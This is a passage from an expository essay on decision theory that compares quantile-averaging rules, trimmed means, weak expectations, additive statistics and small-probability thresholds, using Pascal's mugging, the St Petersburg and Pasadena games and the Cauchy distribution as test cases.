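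M_n can also give sensible answers about both the seat belt and Pascal's mugging, which was difficult for single quantiles. Suppose n is one million. An unbelted driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on a trip, so ten of the 999,999 quantiles are death. This gives death almost exactly the weight it would have in an expectation, so the driver wears the belt if death is more than about 100,000 times as bad as the nuisance of wearing it. Bostrom's mugger has a 10^-16 chance of keeping his promise, which is far below the cut-off, so the agent keeps the wallet. Unlike an agent who gets both answers right by maximising a very low quantile, this agent would also pay 1 dollar for a 99.999% chance of a million dollars.

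This agent still makes some choices that are hard to defend. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to remove a one-in-two-million chance of human extinction, if it considered that choice alone. It also gives no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people, but it values a two-in-a-million chance of saving them as highly as saving about 8,000 people for certain.

Armstrong noted that, unlike a median maximiser, an agent who maximises M_n will pay Pascal's mugger if n is large enough. If n is 10^16, the agent refuses Bostrom's deal. If n is 10^16 + 1, one of the 10^16 quantiles is the mugger's reward of 10^18 happy days. This adds 100 days to the average, so the agent hands over the wallet.

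But if the agent fixes n first, it will refuse every mugger whose promise has a probability of 1/n or less. A mugger who knows n can get around this only by making his promise slightly more credible. He can then offer a reward large enough to outweigh anything the agent could lose. A bounded utility function instead limits how much the size of a reward can matter, but sets no probability below which rewards stop counting.

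### Where the number of bets comes in

Houshalter argued against expected utility because agents face a finite number of bets, N. But the formula for M_n does not include N. An agent that wants the rule to take N into account could choose n according to N, or apply the rule to the total outcome of all its bets.

The simplest version of the first approach sets n equal to N. The agent then ignores a prize if it would expect to win the prize at most once in N attempts. This is nearly the same cut-off as in the first version of Sotala's rule. In his example, an agent with 1.9 billion deals ahead of it ignores a chance of 10^-21 under either rule.

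If a prize has a probability of 1/N, an agent that makes N independent attempts expects to win it once and has about a 63% chance of winning it at least once. An agent that wants to ignore only the prizes it will probably never win should therefore set n to about 1.44 × N.

Another argument favors a smaller n. An agent who averages over outcomes because luck evens out needs enough bets for that to happen. If tickets cost 1 dollar and pay 2/p dollars with a small probability p, a buyer needs about 16/p tickets to have a 98% chance of being ahead. By that standard, N bets are enough only for prizes with a probability above 16/N, which suggests setting n to about N/16. The horizon therefore narrows the choice of n, but the highest remaining value is still more than 20 times the lowest.

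The agent must also decide what to count as a bet. A driver who counts only the 40,000 car trips of a lifetime (n = 40,000) will ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per trip and never wear a seat belt. If the driver also counts crossing the street, climbing ladders and every other small risk, n may be in the millions, and the driver will wear a seat belt under the same rule.

Under the second approach, the agent keeps n fixed and calculates M_n for the total. The horizon affects the distribution of the total instead of the formula. In N independent attempts, the chance of winning a prize at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about N × p when N × p is small. The prize affects M_n if that chance is above 1/n, so the cut-off for a single attempt falls from 1/n to roughly 1/(n × N).

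If each ticket again has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 2 million dollars, an agent who judges each ticket separately will buy none unless n is above a million. But a bundle of 1,000 tickets has about a 0.1% chance of containing a winner. If n is 1,100, one of the 1,099 quantiles includes a prize, and M_n for the bundle is a profit of about 820 dollars, compared with an expected profit of 1,000 dollars. In Sotala's example, the chance that any of the 1.9 billion deals pays off is still only 1.9 × 10^-12, so an agent who considers them all together refuses them unless n is above about 500 billion.

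For ordinary bets, the choice of n barely matters with this approach. If the bets are independent and of comparable size, their total is roughly normally distributed. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so each quantile above the mean has a counterpart equally far below it, and the average of the quantiles is close to the mean for any n. Someone who used only the quartiles of the total would therefore rank long series of ordinary bets almost the same way as someone who used the expectation.

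The choice of n matters again when the risks are larger. Suppose an agent regards death as so much worse than wearing a seat belt that it will put up with any amount of inconvenience to keep death out of the quantiles it averages. It will still take as much of the risk as it can without affecting the lowest quantile. Using M_4, it leaves the belt off for about 28,800 of its 40,000 trips, for a lifetime risk of dying in a car just below 25%. Using M_100, it leaves the belt off for about 1,000 trips, for a risk just below 1%. Considering a lifetime as a whole makes the agent more careful, but how careful still depends on n, and the number of trips gives no basis for choosing n.

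### The St Petersburg game and Feller's fee

The St Petersburg game, which pays 2^k dollars if the first heads comes on toss k, gives another way to compare n with N. When n is a power of two, n/2 of the quantiles in M_n are 2 dollars, n/4 are 4 dollars, n/8 are 8 dollars, and so on up to a single quantile of n dollars. Each group adds up to n dollars, and there are log2(n) groups. Therefore

M_n = n × log2(n) / (n − 1).

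This is 2 dollars for n = 2, about 2.67 for n = 4, 10.01 for n = 1,024 and 20.00 for n = 2^20 (about a million). An agent who maximises M_n will therefore pay a modest amount for the game, and doubling n raises that amount by only about a dollar.

If n is 2^k, M_n is exactly the average payoff of games that pay at most 2^k dollars. *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit* (Berkes, Györfi and Kevei, 2015) gives this average as k/(1 − 2^-k). An agent with n = 1,024 therefore values the game as highly as it would if it knew that the first heads would come within ten tosses.

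In 1945, William Feller proposed a fee for players who play the game many times. He proved that the ratio of the total payout from N games to N × log2(N) tends to 1 in probability, meaning that the ratio is very likely to be close to 1 when N is large. *On Steinhaus' resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Csörgő and Simons, 1993) explains that a fee of log2(N) dollars per game is "fair" in this sense. For 1,024 games, the fee is 10 dollars per game, while M_n with n = 1,024 is 10.01 dollars.

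This comparison comes from putting the two formulas side by side, and appears in neither Armstrong's post nor the paper by Csörgő and Simons. But Csörgő and Simons discuss a 1949 proposal by Hugo Steinhaus that helps to explain the match. Steinhaus suggested charging a different fee for each game, in the sequence 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16 and so on. Half of the fees are 2 dollars, a quarter are 4 dollars, and each amount appears as often as the game pays it in the long run. The first 1,023 fees are the 1,023 quantiles in M_1024 in a different order, so their average is exactly M_1024. The quantiles are like the results of 1,023 games in which every prize comes up as often as expected.

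The match therefore gives some support to setting n equal to N. For this game at least, an agent who does so will pay about what a typical run of N games returns. But the match does not show that N is the only suitable choice, because Feller's result concerns a ratio whose limit does not change when a fixed amount is added to the fee. Setting n to 2N raises M_n by about a dollar, so the fee is still fair in Feller's sense.

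The fee also doesn't give both sides an equal chance of coming out ahead. Csörgő and Simons calculated that if a player pays Feller's price for 32 games, the banker makes a profit only about 18% of the time, and for large N about 20.7% of the time. To make a profit half the time, the banker would have to charge about log2(N) + 2.6 dollars per game, which is about 12.6 dollars for 1,024 games. M_n first exceeds that amount when n is 2,049, about twice N, because an extra quantile of 4,096 dollars raises it from about 11 dollars to 13. By n = 4,096, M_n is back to about 12 dollars.

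Even if each side is equally likely to profit, the banker can never gain more than the fees, while the player may win a huge prize. In an endless series of games, the ratio of the total payout to N × log2(N) occasionally becomes arbitrarily large, but Berkes and colleagues report that it converges to 1 with probability 1 if one removes the largest win so far. Feller's fee therefore reflects what the games pay apart from their largest win, and M_n likewise does not depend on the size of the most extreme prizes.

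For a single game, Feller's formula gives a fee of zero, although the player is certain to win at least 2 dollars. The fee is an approximation for long runs, so an agent with only one or a few bets cannot use its agreement with M_n to decide what to do.

### Related measures in statistics

The first commenter on Armstrong's post asked why he was reinventing the wheel, since there is already a large literature on summary statistics. Another pointed to robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few extreme observations cannot distort, and gave the trimmed mean as an example. The trimmed mean is the average of the observations left after discarding the same percentage from the top and the bottom. Discarding nothing gives the mean, and discarding almost half from each end gives the median.

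A trimmed mean has a cut-off like that of M_n, but a prize's weight increases gradually above it. If an agent discards the best 1% and the worst 1% of a distribution, a prize with a probability of 1% has no effect. With a probability of 1.1%, only the part above 1% counts, so the prize has a weight of about 0.001. In M_100, the weight jumps from zero to about 0.01. For the 10% lottery, the trimmed mean rises steadily towards 10 as the agent discards less. Trimming therefore has the same basic effect as averaging quantiles, but it avoids the arbitrary reversals between one n and the next.

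John Tukey's trimean is a related measure. It averages the three quartiles but counts the median twice, giving (lower quartile + 2 × median + upper quartile)/4. Armstrong's version weights the three equally, and gjm guessed that Tukey's would be better for most purposes. All of these measures are L-estimators, which are weighted averages of sorted observations. As gjm noted, statisticians usually apply them to a sample, whereas Armstrong applied his to the distribution itself. When used to compare lotteries, M_n weights outcomes by rank and violates the independence axiom, as do some established alternatives to expected utility.

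Houshalter's earlier compromise, the median of the averages of n draws, also uses samples. One commenter on Armstrong's earlier post objected that anyone who can draw samples already knows the distribution, so sampling only adds noise. Another replied that good methods exist for sampling from distributions nobody can calculate. Repeating the sampling without limit would also remove the noise.

Houshalter wrote that with n = 100 this rule would roughly ignore anything with less than a 1% chance of happening. The exact cut-off for a prize is about 0.69%, since that is the probability at which 100 draws have an even chance of including it. The table compares all these rules:

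| Rule | Rescue plan | 10% chance of saving 100 | A prize counts only if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 16 | 0 | 50% |
| Mean after removing 25% from each end | 24.4 | 0 | 25% |
| Average of the quartiles, M_4 | 44 | 0 | 25% |
| Tukey's trimean | 37 | 0 | 25% |
| M_100 | 37.4 | 9.09 | 1% |
| Mean after removing 1% from each end | 37.8 | 9.18 | 1% |
| Median of averages of 100 draws | about 38 | 10 | 0.69% |
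| Expected value | 38 | 10 | 0 |

Of these rules, the median of averages is the most clearly connected to a finite number of bets. When n = N, it is the median payoff per bet for an agent who takes the same bet N times. For large N, its value for the St Petersburg game is about log2(N) + 2.6 dollars, the price at which the banker and the player are equally likely to profit. Houshalter abandoned it for M_n, which he considered much better and expected to give about the same results. The results are often similar, but M_n cannot be interpreted as directly in terms of N bets.

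### What makes one compromise better than another

The commenter Lumifer asked Armstrong what he was optimising for, and what criteria he would use to tell a good compromise between the median and the mean from a bad one. Without such criteria, there is no reason to prefer M_100 to M_1000, or either to a trimmed mean.

Statisticians judge estimates by criteria such as efficiency and breakdown point. Efficiency measures how close an unbiased estimate comes to having the least possible random variation. For large samples from a normal distribution, the mean has an efficiency of 1 and the median about 0.64, although the median can be more efficient if extreme values are common. The breakdown point is the share of the data that errors must corrupt before they can move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is effectively zero for the mean, one half for the median, and one quarter for the trimean. The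 trimean is a compromise, less efficient than the mean for normal data but much less vulnerable to errors.

These criteria do not transfer easily to decisions, as gjm acknowledged. A statistician uses a sample to estimate an unknown quantity, but Armstrong's agent already knows the whole distribution, so there is no random variation to reduce and efficiency is irrelevant. The breakdown point corresponds to the cut-off at 1/n, but a statistician ignores an extreme observation because it may be a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, while a one-in-a-million chance of death is a real possibility.

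Robustness may still matter if the agent doesn't trust its own probabilities. Nobody can tell whether a mugger's chance of having magic powers is 10^-16 or 10^-13. The expected value of his offer is 1,000 times higher in the second case, while M_n with n = one million is the same in both. But an agent who is unsure whether a probability is slightly above or below 1/n is worse off with M_n, because a tiny error can determine whether an enormous prize counts. Robustness is a reason to prefer a trimmed mean, and perhaps to ignore probabilities that the agent cannot estimate, but it has nothing to do with the number of bets.

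Houshalter told Lumifer that the choice is somewhat subjective, because no law of the universe makes one approach right and there is no objective way to compress a whole distribution into a single number. The answer to a similar question in the discussion of the median had been that a rule should match the behaviour we actually want. Houshalter asked what humans do want, and Lumifer replied that they had finally reached the interesting questions.

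In the comments on *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter again proposed judging a rule by how closely its decisions would match those of the person using it. A commenter asked why anybody would need a system to make the decisions they were going to make anyway. One reply was that Houshalter clearly wanted a system for deciding how people should choose, not a description of how they do. A rule can match people's decisions and still guide them if they are confident about some choices and want guidance on others. Someone who is sure about both the seat belt and Bostrom's mugger, considered as single choices, can infer that n should be at least 100,000 and at most 10^16. But this range is enormous, and the agent would need guidance about exactly the probabilities that lie within it.

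Houshalter's answer also weakens his case against expected utility. He had dismissed changes to the utility function as inelegant, but if the choice of rule is subjective and meant to reproduce the behaviour we want, an agent can adjust the cap on a bounded utility function for the same purpose. Choosing n is no less arbitrary than choosing the cap. His original objection was supposed to be stronger than a preference for certain behaviour, because it claimed that maximising the expectation gives worse results when N is finite. To say that M_n gives better results, he would need a standard for comparing results, which Lumifer had asked for.

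The most promising standard is the long-run argument. Luck tends to even out for outcomes that will recur many times in N bets. This gives an agent a reason to average over those outcomes, but not over prizes that will probably never come up. That would explain why M_n averages over the middle of a distribution and ignores the extremes. But on this view the cut-off should depend on N and on how confident the agent wants to be of coming out ahead, and Armstrong's formula includes neither.

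## Distributions without a mean, and sums of independent bets

If a lottery has a mean, M_n approaches it as n grows. For some lotteries without a mean, M_n still approaches a limit, and Armstrong wondered whether this limit was a good way to extend the mean. He and gjm agreed that under a good extension, the value of the sum of two lotteries should be the sum of their values.

### The Cauchy distribution

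Armstrong's example was the Cauchy distribution. Imagine a spinner one metre from an endless straight wall, pointing at the wall in a random direction. Measure how far along the wall it points from the nearest spot, counting distances to the left as negative. If a lottery pays this number in dollars, its payoff has a Cauchy distribution, and its quantiles are

Q(t) = tan(π(t − 1/2)).

The quartiles are −1 and 1 dollar, but Q(0.99) is about 32 dollars and Q(0.999) about 318. The gains contribute infinity to the expected value and the losses contribute minus infinity, so the lottery has no mean. Still, the distribution is symmetric around zero, so M_n is 0 for every n.

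gjm compared this with the Cauchy principal value, a standard way to assign numbers to integrals that do not converge. To find the principal value of a lottery, we add up only the contributions of payoffs between −y and y, and then let y grow. This trims the distribution by size. M_n trims it by probability, because it ignores roughly the same share of probability at each end, however large the payoffs there are.

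Both methods give 0 for the Cauchy distribution, but they can disagree. Suppose a coin toss decides between the Cauchy lottery and a second game, in which the player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, the player is equally likely to win or lose 8^k dollars. Gains and losses are symmetric, so both methods give 0. Adding one dollar to every outcome raises every quantile by a dollar, so M_n is then 1 for every n.

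The principal value no longer exists. If y is 8^5, or 32,768, the calculation includes a loss of 32,767 dollars but leaves out the matching gain of 32,769. The loss has a probability of 1/128, so it lowers the result by about 256 dollars. With a slightly larger y, the calculation also includes the gain, and the result is close to 1 again. These swings get bigger as y grows.

M_n doesn't always have a limit either. If we double all the gains in the Cauchy lottery and leave the losses alone, M_n grows without limit, by about 73 cents for each tenfold increase in n. It can also oscillate, as it does in a version of the St Petersburg game where the player wins 2^k dollars if the first heads comes on an odd toss k, and loses 2^k dollars if k is even. The expected value would be 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on. M_n is exactly 0 when n is 256 or 1,024, but about 1 when n is 512 or 2,048, and the alternation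 never stops.

Armstrong had found other distributions for which M_n has no limit. None of them was bounded by a multiple of a power of 1/x, and he thought such a bound might be the key requirement for a limit to exist. The alternating game seems to rule this out, because the chance of winning or losing x dollars or more in it is never above 2/x, yet M_n has no limit.

### Weak expectations and the Pasadena game

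The existence of a limit does not by itself justify using it as the value of a lottery. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposed a value justified by what a game pays when someone plays it repeatedly. A game has a weak expectation μ if, for any positive margin, the probability that the average payoff of N independent plays differs from μ by more than that margin approaches 0 as N grows. This definition uses the conclusion of the weak law of large numbers as its condition.

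His main example was the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, on toss k. If k is odd, the player receives 2^k/k dollars, and if k is even, the player pays 2^k/k dollars. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

In this order the sum is ln 2, or about 0.69 dollars. But if we take two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, the sum is about 1.04, and we can get any other number by choosing a suitable order. The game has no expected value because there is no reason to prefer one order over another.

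This causes trouble even for an easy comparison. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with one dollar added to every payoff, so it is plainly better. Yet Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that a standard set of axioms for expected utility allows an agent to prefer the Pasadena game.

Easwaran proved that the Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, or about 0.69. The Altadena game's weak expectation is one dollar higher, so weak expectations rank the two games correctly. The average payoff over repeated plays of the Pasadena game converges to ln 2 only in probability. At any particular late stage the average is very probably close to ln 2, but Sprenger and Heesen report in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that in an endless series of plays it will, with probability 1, eventually take arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values.

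As n grows, M_n approaches ln 2, which is also the weak expectation here. If n is 2^K, M_n is n/(n − 1) times the sum of the first K terms of the series above, which is about 0.646 for n = 1,024 and 0.669 for n = 2^20.

The Cauchy distribution has no weak expectation, because the average of N independent Cauchy payoffs has the same distribution as a single one. Suppose an agent receives an extra dollar each time it plays the Cauchy lottery, so that M_n is 1. Its chance of being ahead is 75% after one play and still 75% after a million, whereas with ordinary favourable bets that chance would approach certainty. The long-run argument therefore gives no support to the value that M_n assigns to the lottery.

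Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2026), in *Monotone Additive Statistics on Heavy-Tailed Convolution Semigroups*, describe Andrey Kolmogorov's exact conditions for a weak expectation. First, the chance of winning more than x minus the chance of losing more than x, integrated over x from 0 to N, must approach a finite limit as N grows. Second, N times the chance of winning or losing more than N must approach 0. The standard Cauchy distribution meets the first condition but fails the second, because that product approaches 2/π, or about 0.64.

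### Which improbable outcomes to ignore

Easwaran thought the long run should also guide a single play. An agent that repeatedly pays slightly more than the weak expectation will very probably end up behind, so it should not pay that much even once. *Decision Theory Without Finite Standard Expected Value* (Lauwers and Vallentyne, 2015) endorsed and extended his proposal. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander, 2011) used a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

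Sprenger and Heesen objected to the reasoning even for repeated play. The average of N Pasadena games is very probably near ln 2, but this supports a price of ln 2 only if the agent may ignore the improbable cases in which the average is far from ln 2. The average has no expected value, however large N is. If the agent ignores only the worst outcomes, with a tiny total probability, the rest have an infinite expected value, and if it ignores only the best, the rest have an expected value of minus infinity.

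Sprenger and Heesen think it begs the question to reply that the agent should trim both ends evenly, because this reply assumes that one way of ignoring outcomes is privileged. Their objection applies directly to M_n, which trims both ends evenly by definition.

The ratio in which we trim the two ends matters more for some lotteries than for others. If we trim probability from the bottom and top of the Pasadena game in any fixed ratio, and then let both amounts shrink to zero, the result is still ln 2. To get a different answer, the agent must trim the two ends in ever more unequal proportions, or leave one end alone. For the Cauchy lottery, trimming twice as much from the bottom as from the top gives (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22, and trimming twice as much from the top gives −0.22. The Cauchy lottery's value of 0 therefore depends on trimming the ends equally, and the agent would need a reason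 for doing so.

Sprenger and Heesen's own solution was to bound utility. Suppose several people have different utility functions for money, all continuous, increasing and bounded. Each person can name a sure amount that is exactly as good as receiving the average payoff of N plays. Sprenger and Heesen proved that as N grows, all these amounts approach the weak expectation, even if the people value a single play very differently. They note that this result for the average payoff does not extend to the total, which is what an agent receives from N plays at full stakes.

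### M_n does not add up

Armstrong wanted an additive extension of the mean, but M_n is not additive for a fixed n, even for very simple lotteries. Take n = 20 and a lottery that saves 100 people with probability 0.04 and otherwise nobody. The chance of success is below the cut-off of 1/20, so M_20 is 0. Two independent lotteries of this kind save at least 100 people with probability

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784.

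This is above the cut-off, and M_20 is about 5.26. The agent would not sacrifice anything for either lottery alone, but it would give up five lives for the two together.

With losses, the signs reverse. A 4% chance of losing 100 people counts as 0, and two such independent chances together count as −5.26. An agent that judges each risk separately will accept both for a trivial benefit, although it would refuse them if it judged them together.

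The limit of M_n as n grows does better. Fritz and colleagues discuss a rule σ that values a lottery X at

σ(X) = ∫ [P(X > x) − P(X < −x)] dx from 0 to infinity,

where P stands for probability. This is the area between two curves, one for the chance of winning more than x and the other for the chance of losing more than x. It equals the mean if there is one, and it is 0 for every symmetrical lottery, including the Cauchy. They proved that σ is additive and respects stochastic dominance among lotteries for which the total area between the curves is finite. Trimming equal probabilities from both ends, by ever smaller amounts, measures the same area along the other axis, so it gives the same value for these lotteries.

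Armstrong can therefore have an additive extension of the mean that covers the Cauchy distribution. But σ gives no value to the Pasadena game, where the curves cross repeatedly and the total area between them is infinite. Fritz and colleagues point out that some lotteries have a weak expectation but no σ, and vice versa.

### Additive rules that respect dominance

No extension can cover everything. Fritz and colleagues proved two theorems about additive rules that respect dominance and give every lottery they cover a finite number:

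- If the rule covers exactly the lotteries with a finite mean, it must be a multiple of the expected value.
- If it covers all lotteries, it must give every one of them the value 0.

The first theorem strengthens an earlier result of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, which concerned lotteries whose moments are all finite. The difficult step is to show that rare, enormous prizes cannot raise a lottery's value above its mean. If they could, adding up many independent copies of the lottery would multiply the excess. Replacing the ordinary outcomes of the sum by their average, and then subtracting that average, would leave a lottery that almost always pays nothing but has a very high value. Fritz and colleagues construct a single lottery with a finite mean that dominates a sequence of these, with values above 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its value would have to exceed every finite number, which is impossible.

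The St Petersburg game shows why the second theorem holds. Suppose a rule assigns a sure dollar the value 1. By the first theorem, it must assign the game the value 10 if play stops after ten tosses, 20 if it stops after twenty, and so on. The full game dominates all these versions, so its value would have to exceed every number. The rule must therefore assign a sure dollar the value 0, and a further argument shows that it assigns 0 to everything else too. Allowing infinite values avoids the problem for lotteries without losses, but the value of a lottery such as the Cauchy would then be infinity minus infinity.

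More rules are available if all payoffs lie between fixed limits. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, considered rules that value every sure amount at itself. They proved that such a rule Φ is additive and respects dominance if and only if it is a weighted average of rules of the form

K_a(X) = (1/a) × log E[e^(aX)].

K_a(X) is the natural logarithm of the expected value of e^(aX), divided by a. When a is negative, bad outcomes count for more and the rule is cautious, while a positive a makes good outcomes count for more. K_a approaches the expected value of X as a approaches 0, the lowest possible payoff as a goes to −∞, and the highest as a goes to ∞. The weighted average of K_a over different values of a is Φ(X) = ∫ K_a(X) dμ(a), where μ assigns the weights, which add up to 1.

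K_a is additive because, for independent X and Y, the average of e^(aX) × e^(aY) is the product of the two separate averages, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The table compares these rules with M_20:

| Rule | One 4% chance of saving 100 | Two independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| M_20 | 0 | 5.26 |
| Lowest payoff | 0 | 0 |
| K_a with a = −0.01 | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| Expected value | 4 | 8 |
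| K_a with a = 0.01 | 6.65 | 13.29 |
| Highest payoff | 100 | 200 |

For finite a, K_a ranks lotteries by expected utility with an exponential utility function. The capped function B × (1 − e^(−n/B)), which leads an agent to refuse Pascal's mugger if B is not too high, gives the same ranking as K_a with a = −1/B. Averages of several K_a generally violate the independence axiom, so an agent can be additive without maximising expected utility. The only quantile rules on the list are the lowest and highest payoffs. Of the listed rules, only the expected value is finite for every lottery with a finite mean.

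Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, replaced dominance with the requirement that the rule never prefer a lottery to a less spread-out one with the same mean. The rule must also be additive and value a sure amount at exactly that amount. If it covers all lotteries with a finite variance, it must be the mean minus c times the variance, for some c ≥ 0. If it must also cover all lotteries with a finite pth moment for some p below 2, which can have infinite variance, it must be the mean. This answers a question about the variance that Fritz and colleagues had left open.

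Whitmeyer's theorem does not provide a new rule for an agent who respects dominance. A 4% chance of saving 100 people has a mean of 4 and a variance of 384. With c = 0.05, its value (the mean minus c times the variance) is 4 − 19.2 = −15.2. The agent would therefore rather save nobody for certain than take the bet, which violates dominance because the bet can't do worse and might save 100 people.

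### Why a rule that responds to the horizon cannot be additive

If Φ is additive, N independent repetitions of X have the value N × Φ(X), so the agent ranks N repetitions of X above N repetitions of Y exactly when it ranks a single X above a single Y. This holds for the expected value and for every cautious rule on Mu and colleagues' list. Samuelson's colleague cannot have been following any of these rules, because he refused one bet but was willing to take a hundred.

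Houshalter wanted the decision to depend on the number of bets. An additive rule cannot reject a single bet but accept a long series of the same bet, so any choice of quantiles that removed the mismatch in M_20 would also have made the rule indifferent to the horizon. An agent could make its decisions depend on N by using a different additive rule for each N, such as K_a with a approaching 0 as N grows, but then its values for series of different lengths would not add up.

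Giving up additivity is costly for an agent who makes its choices separately. Suppose it faces 20 independent choices between two options and applies M_20 to each:

- A pays 1 dollar with probability 0.96 and loses 100 dollars otherwise.
- B pays 100 dollars with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise.

M_20 is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the agent chooses A every time. It then has a 44% chance of gaining 20 dollars, and otherwise loses at least 81 dollars. If it had chosen B every time, it could not have lost anything and would have had a 56% chance of gaining at least 100 dollars, so the total from B dominates the total from A.

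Mu and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Under mild technical conditions, separate choices in independent problems are guaranteed to avoid a dominated total if and only if the agent makes them all by the same additive rule that respects dominance. They had in mind organisations such as a bank, where a trader chooses investments and an administrator chooses insurance without consulting each other. The theorem also applies to one person who considers each decision in isolation. An agent who applied M_20 to the total of all 20 choices would not choose A every time, because M_20 never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it.

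## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

An agent who ranks lotteries by M_n ignores very improbable prizes because none of the quantiles in the average falls among them. A more direct method is to calculate the expected value but leave out any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Sotala proposed a rule of this kind in 2015, and mathematicians and philosophers have defended similar ones since the 18th century.

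### Sotala's rule

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, the threshold depends on how many deals of the same kind an agent can make in a lifetime. If it can make N deals that each pay off with probability p, it expects N × p successes. In the simplest version of the rule, the agent treats the deals as worthless if N × p is less than one, and otherwise uses their expected payoff. The cut-off for p is therefore 1/N, the same as for M_n when n equals N.

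In Sotala's example, an agent has 1,000 units of time to spend on one of three actions. G stands for Graham's number, which is far larger than even the number of people Yudkowsky's mugger threatened to kill.

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected utility per attempt | Expected successes | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10^-14 | 10^G | 3.3 × 10^-12 | 0 |
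| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

An agent who maximised expected utility would spend its whole life on B and almost certainly get nothing. Sotala's agent expects only about three successes in a trillion lifetimes, so it ignores B and chooses C. This seems sensible. C has about a 73% chance of paying more in total than A, and a 13% chance of paying nothing.

The rule works less well for short lives. With 499 units of time, the agent expects slightly less than one success from C, so it chooses A, even though C still has twice the expected payoff. Sotala noted that even a 10% chance might be too small to count for someone who could make such a deal only once. Under this rule, someone with a single deal left would ignore every prize that wasn't certain.

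Sotala thought that requiring one expected success was somewhat arbitrary, so he added a parameter R, the smallest expected number of successes that the agent takes seriously. The cut-off is then R/N. He described R as a measure of the agent's attitude to risk, but it could not depend on the size of the payoffs, because a mugger can raise those at will. The example uses R = 1, which Sotala admitted was probably too high, since the agent would not wear a seat belt. He asked readers for an objective way to choose R.

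The two standard cases barely constrain R. A driver who makes 40,000 trips with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death on each expects 0.4 deaths, so the driver wears the belt only if R is at most 0.4. To refuse the 10^-21 deal 1.9 billion times, the agent only needs an R above 1.9 × 10^-12. One commenter objected that choosing an R below one defines Pascal's mugging away by fiat. Another replied that the choice isn't arbitrary, because some threshold gives the best median outcome over a lifetime. For a single type of deal, that threshold is about 0.69 expected successes, which gives the agent an even chance of at least one. The driver would still not wear the belt under this threshold, because 0.4 expected deaths is below it.

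Another commenter disliked making rationality depend on how long someone expects to live, and asked whether 1,000 years spent frozen should count if the person then lives for another century. Sotala replied that life expectancy is just another fact about the world. He said he would refuse a deal with a 99% chance of immediate death and a 1% chance of 20 extra healthy years now, but accept it on his deathbed. However, maximizing expected value already leads to both choices, because a dying person has almost nothing to lose. With R = 1, Sotala's rule gives a dying person no reason to accept, because it ignores a 1% chance that comes only once.

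### Buffon's threshold and Monton's

Nicolas Bernoulli suggested neglecting very small probabilities in response to his St Petersburg game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Daniel Bernoulli, d'Alembert, Buffon and Borel among those who took up the idea, and Jordan, Smith and Monton among its recent defenders. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives three of the thresholds that they and others proposed. The last column shows the value of the St Petersburg game under each threshold. Each prize adds 1 dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth 1 dollar for every prize whose probability is above the threshold.

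| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis | Value of the game in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a man of 56 dies within 24 hours | 13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day | 17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | 50 |

With any of these thresholds, Pascal keeps his wallet, because the mugger's promise has a probability of only 10^-16. But Buffon's threshold is too high for the seat belt case. Buffon reasoned that sensible people ignore the chance of dying today, but a healthy man of 56 can usually do little about that chance. That doesn't mean the man should accept an additional risk of the same size for a trivial benefit. If he did so every day for ten years, he would have about a 31% chance of dying as a result.

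According to Kosonen, Monton holds that people ought to ignore very small probabilities and that each person sets their own threshold, while Smith argues only that ignoring them is permissible. Monton's threshold comes from a judgement about coin tosses and does not depend on how many bets a person will face. Kosonen adds that a subjective threshold is reasonable for someone's own preferences, but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better.

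One commenter on Sotala's post used a threshold of one in ten billion. The commenter reasoned that about ten billion people are alive and at least one of them is probably completely deluded, so nobody can be more certain than that about what they perceive. Another commenter answered that the reason not to plan for being undetectably deluded is that no plan would help, even if such delusion were common. This reply seems right, so the example doesn't support ignoring improbable events that one could prepare for.

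### What counts as an outcome

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to drop every outcome whose probability is below it and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Kosonen calls this naive discounting. It fails when a lottery has many outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the largest prize is 998 dollars, each of the 1,000 outcomes has a probability of 0.001. A player whose threshold is 1 in 100 would ignore them all, even though the game pays about 500 dollars on average and the player can't lose more than one dollar.

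*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group has a probability above the threshold. This would solve the problem with Pruss's game, but the agent would still need a rule for forming the groups, since wide enough groups could include the mugger's reward too.

Naive discounting also violates dominance. A chance of a million dollars that falls below the threshold is worth no more than nothing at all. Monton proposed adding dominance as a separate principle. Using the neglected outcomes only to break ties would also fix this case, but Kosonen has a counterexample to that version. Suppose the threshold is 3%, and consider two lotteries based on the same random draw:

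- A pays 10 dollars with probability 0.50, 100 dollars with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays 10 dollars with probability 0.49, 100 dollars with probability 0.02, and otherwise nothing.

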